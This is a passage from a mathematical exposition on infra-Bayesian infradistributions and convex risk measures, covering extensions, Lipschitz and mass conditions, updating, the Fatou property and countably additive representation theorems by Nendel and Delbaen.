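h(tf + (1 − t)k) = h(tf) + (1 − t)k

for every permitted payoff f, every permitted constant k and every t between 0 and 1. For payoffs between 0 and 1, vertical invariance amounts to h(f + c) = h(f) + c whenever both f and f + c are permitted. Ball derives it from an axiom about preferences called weak certainty independence. If a person prefers a mixture of f with a sure amount to the same mixture of g with that amount, replacing the sure amount in both mixtures must not reverse the preference.

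The example violates this axiom. A mixture of 80% (1, 0) and 20% a sure 0 has the value 0.5, and so does a mixture of 80% a sure 0.625 and 20% a sure 0. If a sure 1 replaces the sure 0 in both mixtures, the first is worth 0.6 and the second 0.7, so the person is no longer indifferent.

### Extending a functional beyond the range

A natural remedy is to extend h to all bounded payoffs and test it there. *Niveloids and Their Extensions* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a functional on a small domain to extend to a concave or convex niveloid (an increasing, cash-additive functional) on the whole space. The paper compares this problem to checking whether a regulator's partly known policy is consistent with a monetary risk measure.

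If an increasing, concave functional h on payoffs between 0 and 1 is vertically invariant, it has an increasing, cash-additive extension to payoffs outside that range. One such extension assigns a payoff f the supremum, over payoffs g between 0 and 1, of h(g) plus the smallest value of f − g. No other such extension can assign f a lower value, because f is at least g plus that smallest value in every state.

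A functional defined on payoffs between 0 and 1 usually has more than one extension to payoffs outside that range. For example, extensions of the entropic functional give different values to a payoff of 0 in the first state and 10 in the second. The smallest extension gives 0.380, the same value as for (0, 1). The original entropic functional gives 0.693. The extension with the largest penalty gives 10 × 0.269 + 0.111 ≈ 2.80, because that penalty excludes every measure that gives the first state a probability above 0.731.

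Kosoy and Appel associate each infradistribution on the restricted domain with its maximal extension, the largest functional on all bounded continuous payoffs that agrees with it and satisfies the conditions for an infradistribution. When the masses are bounded, the maximal extension is the infimum of m(f) + b over the original minimal points (m, b). Every extension must keep those points, because no other points in the set can generate them, and adding any other pair could only lower the infimum.

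If a restricted functional came from a convex risk measure, its minimal points all have mass 1, so its maximal extension is cash-additive. On a finite space, the penalty of this extension is the largest penalty of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. For min { f(1), f(2)/2 + 1/2 }, the maximal extension has the same formula on the larger domain. It assigns the value 2 to a sure payoff of 3, so the test with sure payoffs works again.

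The maximal extension cannot restore a penalty that the restriction removed. In the two-model example, the maximal extension is the expectation under the fair model. It assigns a value of 10 to a payoff of 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good state, whereas the original functional assigns 7.

The minimum of two maximal extensions, as Kosoy and Appel point out, may not be a maximal extension itself. For example, let x and y be the payoffs in the two states. Take the expectation (x + y)/2 as one functional and min { x + 0.5, y }, from the coin-toss problem, as the other. Both formulas are their own maximal extensions, and the smaller of the two is

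min { (x + y)/2, x + 0.5, y }.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, x + 0.5 is never below (x + y)/2, so the combined functional on the restricted domain is min { (x + y)/2, y }. The maximal extension of that functional omits x + 0.5. A payoff of 0 in the first state and 3 in the second is then worth 1.5 if one takes the minimum before extending, but 0.5 if one takes it afterwards.

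## What does the Lipschitz condition add when total mass is not one?

The definition of an infradistribution on all bounded payoffs includes a Lipschitz condition. For some constant L, if two payoffs differ by at most d in every state, their values must differ by at most Ld. Convex risk measures need no such axiom, because monotonicity and cash additivity already imply it with L = 1. Let d be the supremum of |f − g|. Then f ≤ g + d, so

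h(f) ≤ h(g + d) = h(g) + d,

and exchanging f and g gives |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ d. Without cash additivity this proof fails, and the condition excludes some increasing concave functionals.

### Steepness and mass

On the full domain, the smallest Lipschitz constant L is the supremum of the masses λ of the minimal points. It is also the limit of −h(−t)/t as the sure loss t grows. For Kosoy's functional min { 3f(0), f(1) }, this ratio is 3 for every t > 0.

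Suppose h is increasing, concave and finite on all bounded payoffs. Then h can violate the Lipschitz condition only as losses grow without bound. If f and g differ by at most d, then g ≥ f − d, so h(f) − h(g) is at most h(f) − h(f − d), the drop in value when f loses d in every state. Concavity makes this drop larger for lower payoffs, but for payoffs between −R and R it is at most d times a constant that may depend on R. The Lipschitz axiom requires one constant that works for every R.

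Expected exponential utility does not meet this requirement. Let

h(f) = E_P[1 − exp(−f)].

A sure loss of 5 has the value −147, and a sure loss of 10 has a value of about −22,000, so no L is large enough. Yet this functional ranks payoffs exactly as the entropic functional does, since h(f) = 1 − exp(−c(f)), where c(f) is the entropic value of f. The entropic functional is cash-additive and has L = 1, so two functionals can represent the same preferences even if only one of them is Lipschitz.

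The constants also differ. For m = λμ, the supremum of h(f) − m(f) is

b = λH(μ|P) + 1 − λ + λ log λ.

At λ = 1 this is the relative entropy, as in the entropic case. At other masses, λ multiplies the relative entropy, and the remaining terms depend only on the mass. For μ = P, the constant is 0 at mass 1, 0.153 at mass 1/2 and 0.386 at mass 2. Since a probability model's constant now depends on the mass, we have to specify the mass when we refer to the model's penalty.

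### Why the first version allowed uniform continuity

The August 2020 theory, with payoffs between 0 and 1, also accepted functionals that are uniformly continuous but not Lipschitz. Two values of such a functional are as close as desired whenever the payoffs are close enough, but no constant multiple of the distance between payoffs always bounds the difference in values. The earlier example h(x) = √x on a single state is one such functional.

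Kosoy and Appel allowed the weaker condition because they wanted limits of infradistributions to be infradistributions. They measure the distance between two functionals by the largest difference in the values they give to any one payoff. Consider the functionals

hₙ(x) = min { nx, √x }.

Each hₙ is Lipschitz with constant n and differs from √x by at most 1/(4n), so the sequence converges to √x, which is not Lipschitz. Under this distance, a limit of uniformly continuous functionals is uniformly continuous, so the larger class contains its limits.

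A prior over infinitely many hypotheses can also give a functional that is uniformly continuous but not Lipschitz. Let hypothesis i have the functional min { 4ⁱx, 1 } and prior probability 2⁻ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3, …. The prior's functional is the weighted average of these functionals. Its slope at 0 would be the sum of the terms 2⁻ⁱ × 4ⁱ = 2ⁱ, which is infinite. The average is still uniformly continuous because every hypothesis gives values between 0 and 1 and the hypotheses far down the list have little combined weight.

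On the full domain, the weaker condition already implies the Lipschitz condition. Suppose that changing a payoff by at most δ never changes its value by more than 1. Going from 0 to a sure loss of t takes at most t/δ + 1 steps of size at most δ, so h(−t) is at least −t/δ − 1. For large t, a pair with mass above 1/δ would give −t a value below h(−t), so no such pair belongs to the set. The masses are therefore at most 1/δ, which makes h Lipschitz. The functional √x has no finite concave extension to losses, because its slope at 0 is infinite.

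### Masses of at most one

The proof that cash additivity implies L = 1 used only the inequality h(g + d) ≤ h(g) + d for d ≥ 0. For an increasing functional, this inequality is equivalent to the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. On the full domain, the inequality means that no minimal point has mass above 1.

Risk measures with this property exist in finance. A bank sets aside reserves today against a position that pays later. *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity* (2021) explains that cash additivity fails under any uncertainty about the interest rate between the two dates. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, therefore required only that adding a fixed nonnegative amount to the future payoff reduce today's reserve by at most that amount. For example, a regulator who knows only that the discount factor lies between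 0.9 and 0.97 would discount gains by 0.9 and losses by 0.97, so a sure gain of 100 is worth 90 and a sure loss of 100 counts as −97. To represent such a measure, they add a state in which the counterparty defaults. A payoff of f without default and x on default has the value h(f − x) + x, which is cash-additive on the larger space. If a probability measure on that space assigns probability 1 − c to default, it leaves a measure of mass c on the original states. The usual representation on the larger space then becomes h(f) = inf { m(f) + α(m) } over finitely additive measures m of mass at most 1. The minimal α(m) is the supremum of h(f) − m(f), the same formula as for the infra-Bayesian constant. El Karoui and Ravanelli also interpret the mass c as a discount factor. Their measures need not satisfy h(1) = 1. In the regulator's example h(1) = 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 to normalize raises the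 largest mass from 0.97 to about 1.08.

If an infradistribution has h(1) = 1 and no mass above 1, it values every sure payoff up to 1 at face value. Only sure payoffs above 1 can reveal a mass below 1, as with the earlier functional min { f(1), f(2)/2 + 1/2 }.

### When mass and constant determine each other

Kosoy and Appel single out two classes of infradistributions in which the masses may vary but the constant adds no information beyond the measure. An infradistribution is homogeneous if h(af) = a h(f) for every a ≥ 0. By the scaling argument for coherent risk measures, all its minimal points then have b = 0. The infradistribution is therefore a set of measures that need not be probability measures, though normalization requires each mass to be at least 1. Kosoy's functional min { 3f(0), f(1) } is homogeneous.

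An infradistribution is cohomogeneous if

h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) for every a ≥ 0.

This means that h is linear along every ray that starts at the sure payoff 1, whereas a homogeneous h is linear along rays from 0. To find the constant of a measure m with mass λ, write every payoff as 1 + af. Then

h(1 + af) − m(1 + af) = 1 − λ + a { h(1 + f) − 1 − m(f) }.

If the expression in braces is positive for some f, the supremum over a is infinite, so m does not appear in the set. Otherwise the supremum is 1 − λ, attained at a = 0, so every minimal point has b = 1 − λ. Conversely, if λ + b = 1 at every minimal point, then h(1 + af) is 1 plus the infimum of a·m(f), which satisfies the definition.

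Since b cannot be negative, the masses of a cohomogeneous infradistribution are at most 1. Kosoy and Appel interpret such a pair as follows: with probability λ the agent faces the distribution μ, and with probability 1 − λ the experiment never starts and the agent receives a reward of 1. This corresponds to El Karoui and Ravanelli's added state, except that the state has a fixed payoff of 1 instead of representing a default. The example min { f(1), f(2)/2 + 1/2 } is cohomogeneous, and its added state has probability 0 in the first pair and 1/2 in the second.

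If we plot λ horizontally and b vertically, normalization keeps the minimal points on or above both the horizontal axis and the line λ + b = 1. The minimal points of homogeneous infradistributions lie on the horizontal axis at λ ≥ 1. Those of cohomogeneous ones lie on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and those of cash-additive ones lie on the vertical line λ = 1. Any two of these sets meet only at (1, 0), so an infradistribution with any two of the properties is crisp. A homogeneous infradistribution with Lipschitz constant 1 is also crisp, because its masses must all equal 1.

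### Updating on an event with different probabilities

Such sets arise when an agent with a crisp infradistribution observes something. Take two probability measures, and suppose the agent observes an event that has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Let v be the reward the agent would have received if the event had not occurred.

Before normalization, the updated pairs (λ, b) are (0.8, 0.2v) and (0.4, 0.6v). Normalization subtracts 0.2v from both constants and divides everything by 0.4 + 0.4v, which gives

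(2/(1 + v), 0) and (1/(1 + v), v/(1 + v)).

The first mass is always twice the second, so updating preserves the likelihood ratio for every v. If v = 0, the masses are 2 and 1 and both constants are 0, so the result is homogeneous. If v = 1, the pairs of mass and constant are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the result is cohomogeneous. In general, updating preserves homogeneity if the reward off the event is 0 and cohomogeneity if it is 1.

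The choice of v can change what the agent does. Suppose that after the event, action A has an expected reward of 0.6 under the first measure and 0.3 under the second, and that these values are swapped for action B.

| Reward off the event | First pair (λ, b) | Second pair (λ, b) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | (1.33, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
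| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The agent prefers B if v is below 0.3 and A if it is above. It has the same preference if it plans before the observation, when A is worth the smaller of 0.48 + 0.2v and 0.12 + 0.6v and B is worth 0.24 + 0.2v. These two values are equal at v = 0.3.

If v = 0, the agent loses everything when the event doesn't occur. The second measure then describes the worse world because it makes the event less likely, and the agent chooses B to do well there. If v = 1, the event is bad for the agent, so the first measure, which makes the event more likely, describes the worse world.

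With v = 1, a measure that gave the observation probability p has mass p/p*, its relative likelihood, and constant 1 − p/p*, where p* is the highest probability that any measure in the set gave the observation. If two measures gave it probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, the second has mass 0.02 and constant 0.98. With rewards between 0 and 1, the second measure's value is never below 0.98, so this nearly refuted measure hardly ever determines the worst case. With v = 0, the masses are 50 and 1, and the nearly refuted measure determines the worst case unless the other measure's expected reward is less than a fiftieth of its own.

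Kosoy and Appel consider the behavior at v = 1 more sensible and recommend v = 1 for an agent that does not care what happens outside the event. But an agent that would receive 0 there, for instance because it would have died, has to use v = 0 to follow its original plan.

### A penalty, or value from other branches?

In the updating example, as in the coin-toss problem, the constant b is both additional reward from the branch that did not occur and a handicap that makes its measure less likely to determine the worst case. But the comparison with a penalty is exact only at mass 1. To the expected payoff under μ, a pair with mass λ adds

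b − (1 − λ)E_μ[f],

which depends on the payoff unless λ = 1. For the pair (0.5, 0.5), the addition is 0.5 if the expected payoff is 0 and nothing if it is 1. If the expected payoff is 3, the pair's value is only 2, so the pair now subtracts 1 from the expectation. For the pair (2, 0), which has no constant at all, the addition equals the expected payoff. With v = 0, the more likely measure therefore bears a penalty for every positive expected payoff, although its constant is 0. One has to look at the mass and the constant together to see which model the functional disfavors.

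The constant, as a function of the unnormalized measure m, is still a penalty in El Karoui and Ravanelli's sense. We can also interpret many such penalties as rewards received outside the original states, even if they were introduced to express distrust. Suppose that λ + b ≤ K at every minimal point (λμ, b) of an infradistribution. We add two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. We then replace each minimal point by the probability measure that puts mass λ/K on the original states, distributed according to μ, mass b/K on the state with reward 1, and the rest on the state with reward 0. These probability measures generate a crisp infradistribution. Updating it on the original states gives masses λ/K and constants b/K, and normalization multiplies both by K, which restores the original infradistribution.

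The earlier example has a fair model and a pessimistic model with a penalty of 3. Here K = 4, so the original states have probability 1/4 under both models. The other branch has probability 3/4, and its reward is 0 under the fair model and 1 under the pessimistic one. After the agent observes that one of the original states has occurred, the pessimistic model has a constant of (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. We cannot tell from the functional alone whether a supervisor distrusted the pessimistic model or an agent would have earned more under it in another branch.

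This reinterpretation requires bounded constants, because updating a crisp infradistribution can produce only bounded constants when the reward off the event is bounded and normalization does not fail. Relative entropy is bounded on a finite space where P gives every state positive probability, so the entropic penalty can arise from such an update there. On an infinite space, the penalty can be finite at every minimal point and still have no upper bound, in which case it cannot arise from an update with bounded reward off the event.

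## When are countably additive measures enough?

The Lipschitz condition ensures that the values of h converge when payoffs converge uniformly, meaning that the largest difference from the limit in any state tends to 0. It does not ensure this when payoffs converge in every state but not uniformly, and such payoffs distinguish countably additive measures from merely finitely additive ones. On an infinite space, a representation by countably additive measures therefore needs a further condition.

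To find it, suppose that such a representation exists. Let h(f) be the infimum of E_Q[f] + α(Q) over countably additive probability measures Q, and let bounded payoffs f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … decrease to f in every state. By the monotone convergence theorem, E_Q[fₙ] decreases to E_Q[f] for each Q. Hence

lim h(fₙ) = inf over n of inf over Q of { E_Q[fₙ] + α(Q) } = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) } = h(f),

because the order of two infima does not matter. So h is continuous from above. If the payoffs increase instead, the limit over n is a supremum, which one cannot always exchange with an infimum over Q, so h may fail to be continuous from below. The converse is harder. Whether continuity from above guarantees countably additive measures depends on which payoffs h has to value.

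### The Fatou property

Fix a reference probability measure P, and treat two payoffs as the same if they are equal with P-probability 1. The functional h has the Fatou property if

h(f) ≥ lim sup h(fₙ)

whenever payoffs fₙ with a common bound converge to f with P-probability 1. For ρ = −h, this is the inequality ρ(f) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ). Because h is cash-additive, the property amounts to a condition on the acceptance set: if a bounded sequence of acceptable payoffs converges, its limit is acceptable too.

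Without the common bound, even an ordinary expectation would violate this. Suppose h is the expectation under P, and for each n a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays n with probability 1/n. Its net payoff has expectation 0, so it is acceptable. If each winning event contains the ones for larger n, the net payoffs converge with probability 1 to a sure loss of 1, which is not acceptable.

The Fatou property is equivalent to continuity from above. If fₙ decreases to f, monotonicity gives h(fₙ) ≥ h(f) for every n, and the Fatou property implies that the limit of h(fₙ) is at most h(f). Conversely, if fₙ converges to f, let gₙ be the supremum of fₙ and all later payoffs. Then gₙ decreases to f, so h(gₙ) converges to h(f) by continuity from above. Since h(fₙ) ≤ h(gₙ), the limit superior of h(fₙ) is at most h(f).

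As Föllmer and Knispel report, h has this property exactly when h(f) is the infimum of E_Q[f] + α(Q) over countably additive probability measures Q that give probability 0 to every event of P-probability 0. The infimum is a minimum for every payoff f exactly when h is also continuous from below.

Let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The functional from the earlier example, which assigns to each payoff f the largest v such that f ≥ v with probability 1, has the Fatou property but is not continuous from below. The payoffs min(1, nx) all have value 0, but as n grows they increase with probability 1 to a sure payoff of 1, which has value 1. The payoff f(x) = x also has value 0, but its expectation is positive under every permitted Q, so no Q attains the infimum.

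### The role of the Krein–Šmulian theorem

The proof that the Fatou property is sufficient uses the weak-star topology on bounded payoffs. In this topology, payoffs f_i converge to f if E_P[z f_i] converges to E_P[zf] for every integrable z. The continuous linear functionals are exactly the maps f ↦ E_P[zf] with z integrable. If the acceptance set A is weak-star closed, the hyperplane argument for finite spaces still works, with an integrable z in place of the weights. After rescaling, z is the density of a countably additive probability measure.

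So it remains to show that A is weak-star closed, or equivalently that ρ is weak-star lower semicontinuous. The Fatou property does not give this directly because it concerns sequences, and in a non-metrizable topology a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed.

The Fatou property implies that A is weak-star closed. This follows from the Krein–Šmulian theorem, which implies that a convex set of bounded payoffs is weak-star closed if, for every r, its members with |f| ≤ r form a weak-star closed set. To check this condition for A, suppose that fₙ are acceptable payoffs with |fₙ| ≤ r and that E_P|fₙ − f| tends to 0. Some subsequence converges to f with probability 1, so f is acceptable by the Fatou property. Hence the members of A with |f| ≤ r form a set that is closed under convergence in mean. This set is also convex, so by the Hahn–Banach theorem it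 is an intersection of half-spaces E_P[zf] ≥ c with bounded z. Each half-space is weak-star closed, so their intersection is too, as the Krein–Šmulian theorem requires.

Treviño-Aguilar (2011), in *Real-Valued Conditional Convex Risk Measures in Lp(F, R)*, carries out the separation for payoffs that may be unbounded but have a finite p-th moment, for some p ≥ 1. Every real-valued convex risk measure on that space has the Fatou property, because it is continuous in the norm of the space, and payoffs that converge with probability 1 also converge in that norm if a single payoff with a finite p-th moment dominates them all. Convergence with probability 1 does not imply norm convergence in this way for bounded payoffs with the supremum norm, because a bounded sequence can converge with probability 1 without converging uniformly.

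For other spaces of unbounded payoffs, the Fatou property may not be enough. An Orlicz space consists of the payoffs f for which E_P[Φ(|f|/c)] is finite for some c > 0, where Φ is a convex function such as x² or eˣ − 1. *Convex functions on dual Orlicz spaces* (2016) proves that continuity from above still gives the representation on dual Orlicz spaces. The Δ₂-condition requires Φ(2x) to be at most a fixed multiple of Φ(x) for large x. *Closedness of convex sets in Orlicz spaces with applications to dual representation* (2016) shows that if both Φ and its convex conjugate violate this condition, the Krein–Šmulian property fails, and some coherent risk measure has the Fatou property but no representation. This problem does not arise for eˣ − 1, which violates the condition, because its conjugate grows only like y log y and satisfies it.

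### Measurable payoffs without a reference measure

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis usually has no reference measure. For example, if a set of probability measures contains every point mass on the interval from 0 to 1, a reference measure P would have to give positive probability to every point in the interval, which is impossible because the interval is uncountable.

If we drop P but still allow all bounded measurable payoffs, continuity from above no longer guarantees that countably additive measures are enough. Delbaen (2022), in *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces*, gives a counterexample that ignores meager sets, which are topologically small, instead of sets of probability 0. A set is meager if countably many closed sets with empty interior cover it. In [0, 1], the rationals form a meager set and the irrationals do not. Let h(f) be the supremum of the numbers a for which the set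 { f ≤ a } is meager. Then a payoff of 1 on the irrationals and 0 on the rationals has value 1.

This h is a coherent valuation and is continuous from above. If fₙ decreases to f and h(fₙ) > a for every n, then each set { fₙ ≤ a } is meager. Together these sets cover { f < a }. A countable union of meager sets is meager, so { f < a } is meager and h(f) ≥ a.

Suppose that some countably additive probability measure Q and constant b satisfy E_Q[f] + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. A payoff that loses t on a meager set M and nothing elsewhere has value 0, so t·Q(M) ≤ b for every t, and therefore Q(M) = 0. In particular, Q gives probability 0 to every point. We can then surround each rational number with an open interval so small that all these intervals together have probability at most 1/2. The points outside them form a closed set that contains no interval, so this set is meager. But its probability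 is at least 1/2, which is a contradiction. Therefore no countably additive measure can appear in a representation of h.

This difficulty does not arise for continuous payoffs. If a continuous f is below a number a at some point, it is below a on an open interval, which is not meager, so h(f) is the lowest value of f. Point masses, which are countably additive, represent that functional.

Requiring continuity from below on all bounded measurable payoffs would also exclude the example, but Nendel (2022) notes in *Lower Semicontinuity of Monotone Functionals in the Mixed Topology on C_b* that this stronger condition implies the existence of a reference measure. Anyone who wants to work without a reference measure therefore has a good reason to value only continuous payoffs, as Kosoy and Appel do.

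### Why the condition is invisible on a compact space

On a compact metric space X, every increasing, concave and Lipschitz functional h on continuous payoffs is continuous from above. Let continuous payoffs fₙ decrease to a continuous payoff f. For any ε > 0, the sets { fₙ − f ≥ ε } are closed, each contains the next, and no point belongs to all of them. Since X is compact, one of these sets must be empty, so from some n on, fₙ exceeds f by less than ε in every state. Thus fₙ converges uniformly to f, which is Dini's theorem, and h(fₙ) converges to h(f) because h is Lipschitz. The same argument applies to increasing payoffs, so h is also continuous from below.

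On a compact space, the Riesz representation theorem makes every measure in the representation countably additive. On a non-compact space, neither this theorem nor Dini's theorem is enough, because mass can escape without approaching any point of the space. Dini's theorem gives uniform convergence only on compact subsets, and the dual of the space of bounded continuous payoffs contains functionals that are not given by countably additive measures.

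### The lower limit on the natural numbers

Kosoy and Appel overlooked this when they extended their duality theorem to Polish spaces in December 2020. Their proof treated the finite signed measures as the dual space of the bounded continuous payoffs, which is correct on compact spaces but not in general. Appel later found the error with the help of a functional on the natural numbers,

h(f) = lim inf f(n) as n → ∞.

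The value of h is the lowest level to which the payoff keeps returning. Every payoff on the natural numbers is continuous, so h is defined for every bounded sequence. It is increasing and concave, has Lipschitz constant 1, and satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. It is also cash-additive and positively homogeneous, so −h is a coherent risk measure.

The set of affine measures for this functional should contain every pair (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f. A payoff that loses t in state k and nothing elsewhere has value 0, so t·m({k}) ≤ b for every t, and therefore m({k}) = 0. This holds for every k, and m is countably additive, so m = 0. A sure payoff of t then requires b ≥ t for every t. No number b satisfies this, so the set is empty. The measures that represent h are only finitely additive, like the earlier one that assigns each convergent payoff its limit.

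If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, the set is not empty, but it represents a different functional. The payoff that is 0 up to n and 1 afterwards has value 1, but its integral under any countably additive m tends to 0 as n grows. So every constant b in the set is at least 1, and the payoff that is 0 everywhere gets the value 1 instead of 0.

The same payoffs show that h is not continuous from above. As n grows, they decrease to 0 in every state, but h equals 1 on each of them.

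The example refutes the 2020 proof, which used only the continuity and concavity of h. The theorem is still true as stated, because the definition of an infradistribution on a Polish space already required compact almost-support, which for a Lipschitz functional implies continuity from above. Compact almost-support means that, up to a small error, h depends only on the values of payoffs on some compact set. The lower limit does not have this property. Every compact set of natural numbers is finite, and a payoff that is 0 on a given finite set and 1 outside it has lower limit 1, while the zero payoff agrees with it on that set and has lower limit 0.

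### The repaired duality theorem

Appel's repair is a theorem about functionals h on the bounded continuous payoffs of a Polish space, where h is increasing, concave and 1-Lipschitz, with h(0) ≥ 0. Such a functional has a representation by affine measures if and only if it is "Antiscott-continuous". Appel coined this term, which refers to the Scott topology from domain theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, with the order reversed. According to Appel, the equivalence also holds for payoffs between 0 and 1.

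A family of payoffs is downward directed if any two members have a common lower bound that also belongs to the family. Decreasing sequences are the simplest examples. An increasing functional h is Antiscott-continuous if, whenever a downward directed family has an infimum f, the infimum of h over the family is h(f).

The infimum of a family of continuous payoffs can mean either its pointwise infimum or the largest continuous payoff below all its members, which can be smaller. "Supremum" is ambiguous in the same way. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the payoffs min(1, nx) increase with n, and the smallest continuous payoff above all of them is the constant 1, although their pointwise supremum is 0 at x = 0. Under the point mass at 0, each of these payoffs has expectation 0, while the constant has expectation 1. Likewise, the payoffs 1 − min(1, nx) decrease with n, and the largest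 continuous payoff below all of them is 0, but each has expectation 1 under the same point mass.

If we took infima in the order of continuous payoffs, the point mass at 0 would therefore fail to be Antiscott-continuous, even though it has a representation. The theorem is true only for pointwise infima, where the condition does not apply to the payoffs 1 − min(1, nx) because their infimum is discontinuous.

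If infima are taken pointwise, Antiscott-continuity is equivalent to continuity from above. Antiscott-continuity implies continuity from above because a decreasing sequence is a downward-directed family. For the converse, suppose a downward-directed family has a continuous pointwise infimum f. For each k, the open sets on which some member is below f + 1/k cover the space, and countably many of them suffice because the space is Polish. Doing this for every k selects countably many members. Since any two members have a common lower bound in the family, we can choose a decreasing sequence of members that eventually lies below each selected one. This sequence decreases to f, so continuity along sequences gives continuity along the whole family.

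So the condition Appel found missing is what risk theorists call the Fatou property, transferred from bounded random variables to continuous payoffs. Appel's post omits the 115 pages of proofs, which he offers on request. Nendel's proof of the equivalence is public and does not assume a Lipschitz condition.

### Nendel's theorem and the strict topology

Nendel studies increasing functionals U on the bounded continuous payoffs of a Polish space, and obtains a representation when U is convex. In that case, h(f) = −U(−f) is concave. Passing from U to h also exchanges continuity from above and from below, because −fₙ increases when fₙ decreases. Nendel's theorem on continuity from below of U therefore becomes a theorem on continuity from above of h, and lower semicontinuity of U becomes upper semicontinuity of h. The order of payoffs and all limits of monotone sequences are pointwise.

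The theorem uses the strict topology, which Nendel calls the mixed topology. A sequence converges in it exactly when it is bounded and converges uniformly on every compact set. On the real line, a bump of height 1 that moves off to infinity converges to 0, though not uniformly on the whole line. If the height of the bump grows without bound, the sequence does not converge. A number r > 0, compact sets C₁, C₂, … and positive numbers δ₁, δ₂, … determine a neighborhood of the zero payoff, which consists of all finite sums e₁ + … + eₙ in which |eₖ| is less than kr everywhere and less than δₖ on Cₖ. On a compact space, the strict topology is the topology of uniform convergence.

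The strict topology suits the representation problem because it is the finest locally convex topology whose continuous linear functionals are exactly the countably additive signed measures. Appel instead motivates it by the convergence of expectations. If probability measures Qₙ converge weakly to Q and payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f, then the expectation of fₙ under Qₙ converges to the expectation of f under Q, and no weaker notion of convergence for payoffs guarantees this.

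For any increasing h, Nendel proves that the following are equivalent:

- h is continuous from above.
- h is upper semicontinuous in the strict topology.
- h is upper semicontinuous along sequences that converge in the strict topology.
- For every payoff f and all ε > 0 and r ≥ 0, there are a compact set C and a δ > 0 such that h(f + e) ≤ h(f) + ε for every change e with |e| ≤ r everywhere and |e| ≤ δ on C.

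If h is also concave, these conditions hold exactly when h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a finite, countably additive, non-negative measure and b is a number. The measures need not have total mass 1, so the result covers infradistributions as well as convex risk measures.

The condition with the compact set C limits only how much a change far away can raise a value. For example, let h(f) be the infimum of f on the real line, and let f(x) = 1/(1 + x²), so h(f) = 0. If C is the interval from −10 to 10, changes outside C cannot raise the value above f(10) = 1/101, and a change of at most δ on C adds at most δ to this bound. But lowering f by 1 far outside C lowers the value by almost 1, whichever compact set is used. The infimum satisfies the condition, and point masses represent it. The lower limit on the natural numbers violates the condition, because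 adding 1 to the zero payoff outside any finite set raises its value from 0 to 1.

Nendel obtains the compact set by adapting the proof of Ulam's theorem, which states that a probability measure on a Polish space gives some compact set a probability as close to 1 as desired. The argument uses a sequence of points that comes arbitrarily close to every state, and adds to f a bonus that is positive only beyond a given distance from the first n of these points. As n grows, the bonus decreases to 0 in every state. By continuity from above, finitely many points are enough to keep the resulting rise in value as small as desired. Repeating this with ever smaller distances and smaller allowed rises leaves a set that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover. Such a set is compact if it is also closed.

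The strict topology is not metrizable unless the space is compact, and Appel suspected that a functional might be continuous along all strictly convergent sequences without being continuous. The equivalence rules this out for increasing functionals. Nendel's results also show that an increasing functional is continuous in the strict topology exactly when it is continuous both from above and from below, which fits Appel's theorem that the Scott and Antiscott topologies together generate the strict topology.

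For some functionals, it is enough to test events. A capacity c assigns a number to each open set and never decreases when the set grows, but it need not be additive. It is 2-alternating if c(A ∪ B) + c(A ∩ B) ≤ c(A) + c(B) for all open sets A and B. Nendel shows that the Choquet integral with respect to a 2-alternating capacity is a supremum of ordinary integrals under countably additive measures exactly when c(Bₙ) converges to c(B) for all open sets Bₙ that increase to B. After the change of sign, the lower limit is a Choquet integral of this kind, with c(B) = 1 for infinite sets of natural numbers and c(B) = 0 for finite ones. This condition fails because the sets {1, …, n} all have capacity 0, but their union has capacity 1.

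### Delbaen's proof by compactification

Before Nendel, Delbaen had proved the representation theorem itself by another route. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015), in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, had obtained countably additive measures from continuity from below of h. For concave functionals that condition is the stronger one. If payoffs gₙ decrease to 0, concavity gives

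h(f + gₙ) − h(f) ≤ h(f) − h(f − gₙ),

and continuity from below makes the right side tend to 0. Delbaen recalls that Xinpeng Li asked in 2014 whether continuity from above is enough, and that the problem then lay unsolved as a "cold case". Delbaen's first paper on it settles the cash-additive case. Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces*, drops cash additivity, so the measures may have any mass.

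The proof embeds the Polish space X in a compact metric space K. For the natural numbers, K can consist of the numbers and one additional point ∞. A payoff then extends continuously to K exactly when it has a limit, and the Riesz theorem represents h on these payoffs by measures on K. These measures may put mass on ∞, so the proof must show that measures with no mass there are enough to represent h.

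The infimum and the lower limit illustrate the two possibilities. For the infimum, the set contains the point mass at ∞ and the point masses at 1, 2, 3, …, which converge to it, so leaving out the point mass at ∞ changes no value. The lower limit assigns each of these payoffs its limit f(∞), so the point mass at ∞ is the only measure in the set, and no other measure can replace it.

Delbaen shows that continuity from above always allows the replacement. Suppose it did not, because for some ε > 0 the pairs with mass less than ε at ∞ fail to approximate all the others. A separation argument then gives a payoff g whose value would rise by some d > 0 if we used only those pairs. We add to g a bonus of k(1 − 1/n)^j in state n, which tends to k as n grows. Under every pair with mass at least ε at ∞, the bonus is worth at least kε. If kε ≥ d, the value of g with the bonus is at least h(g) + d for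 every j. But as j grows, the bonus decreases to 0 in every state, so by continuity from above the value must tend to h(g), which is a contradiction.

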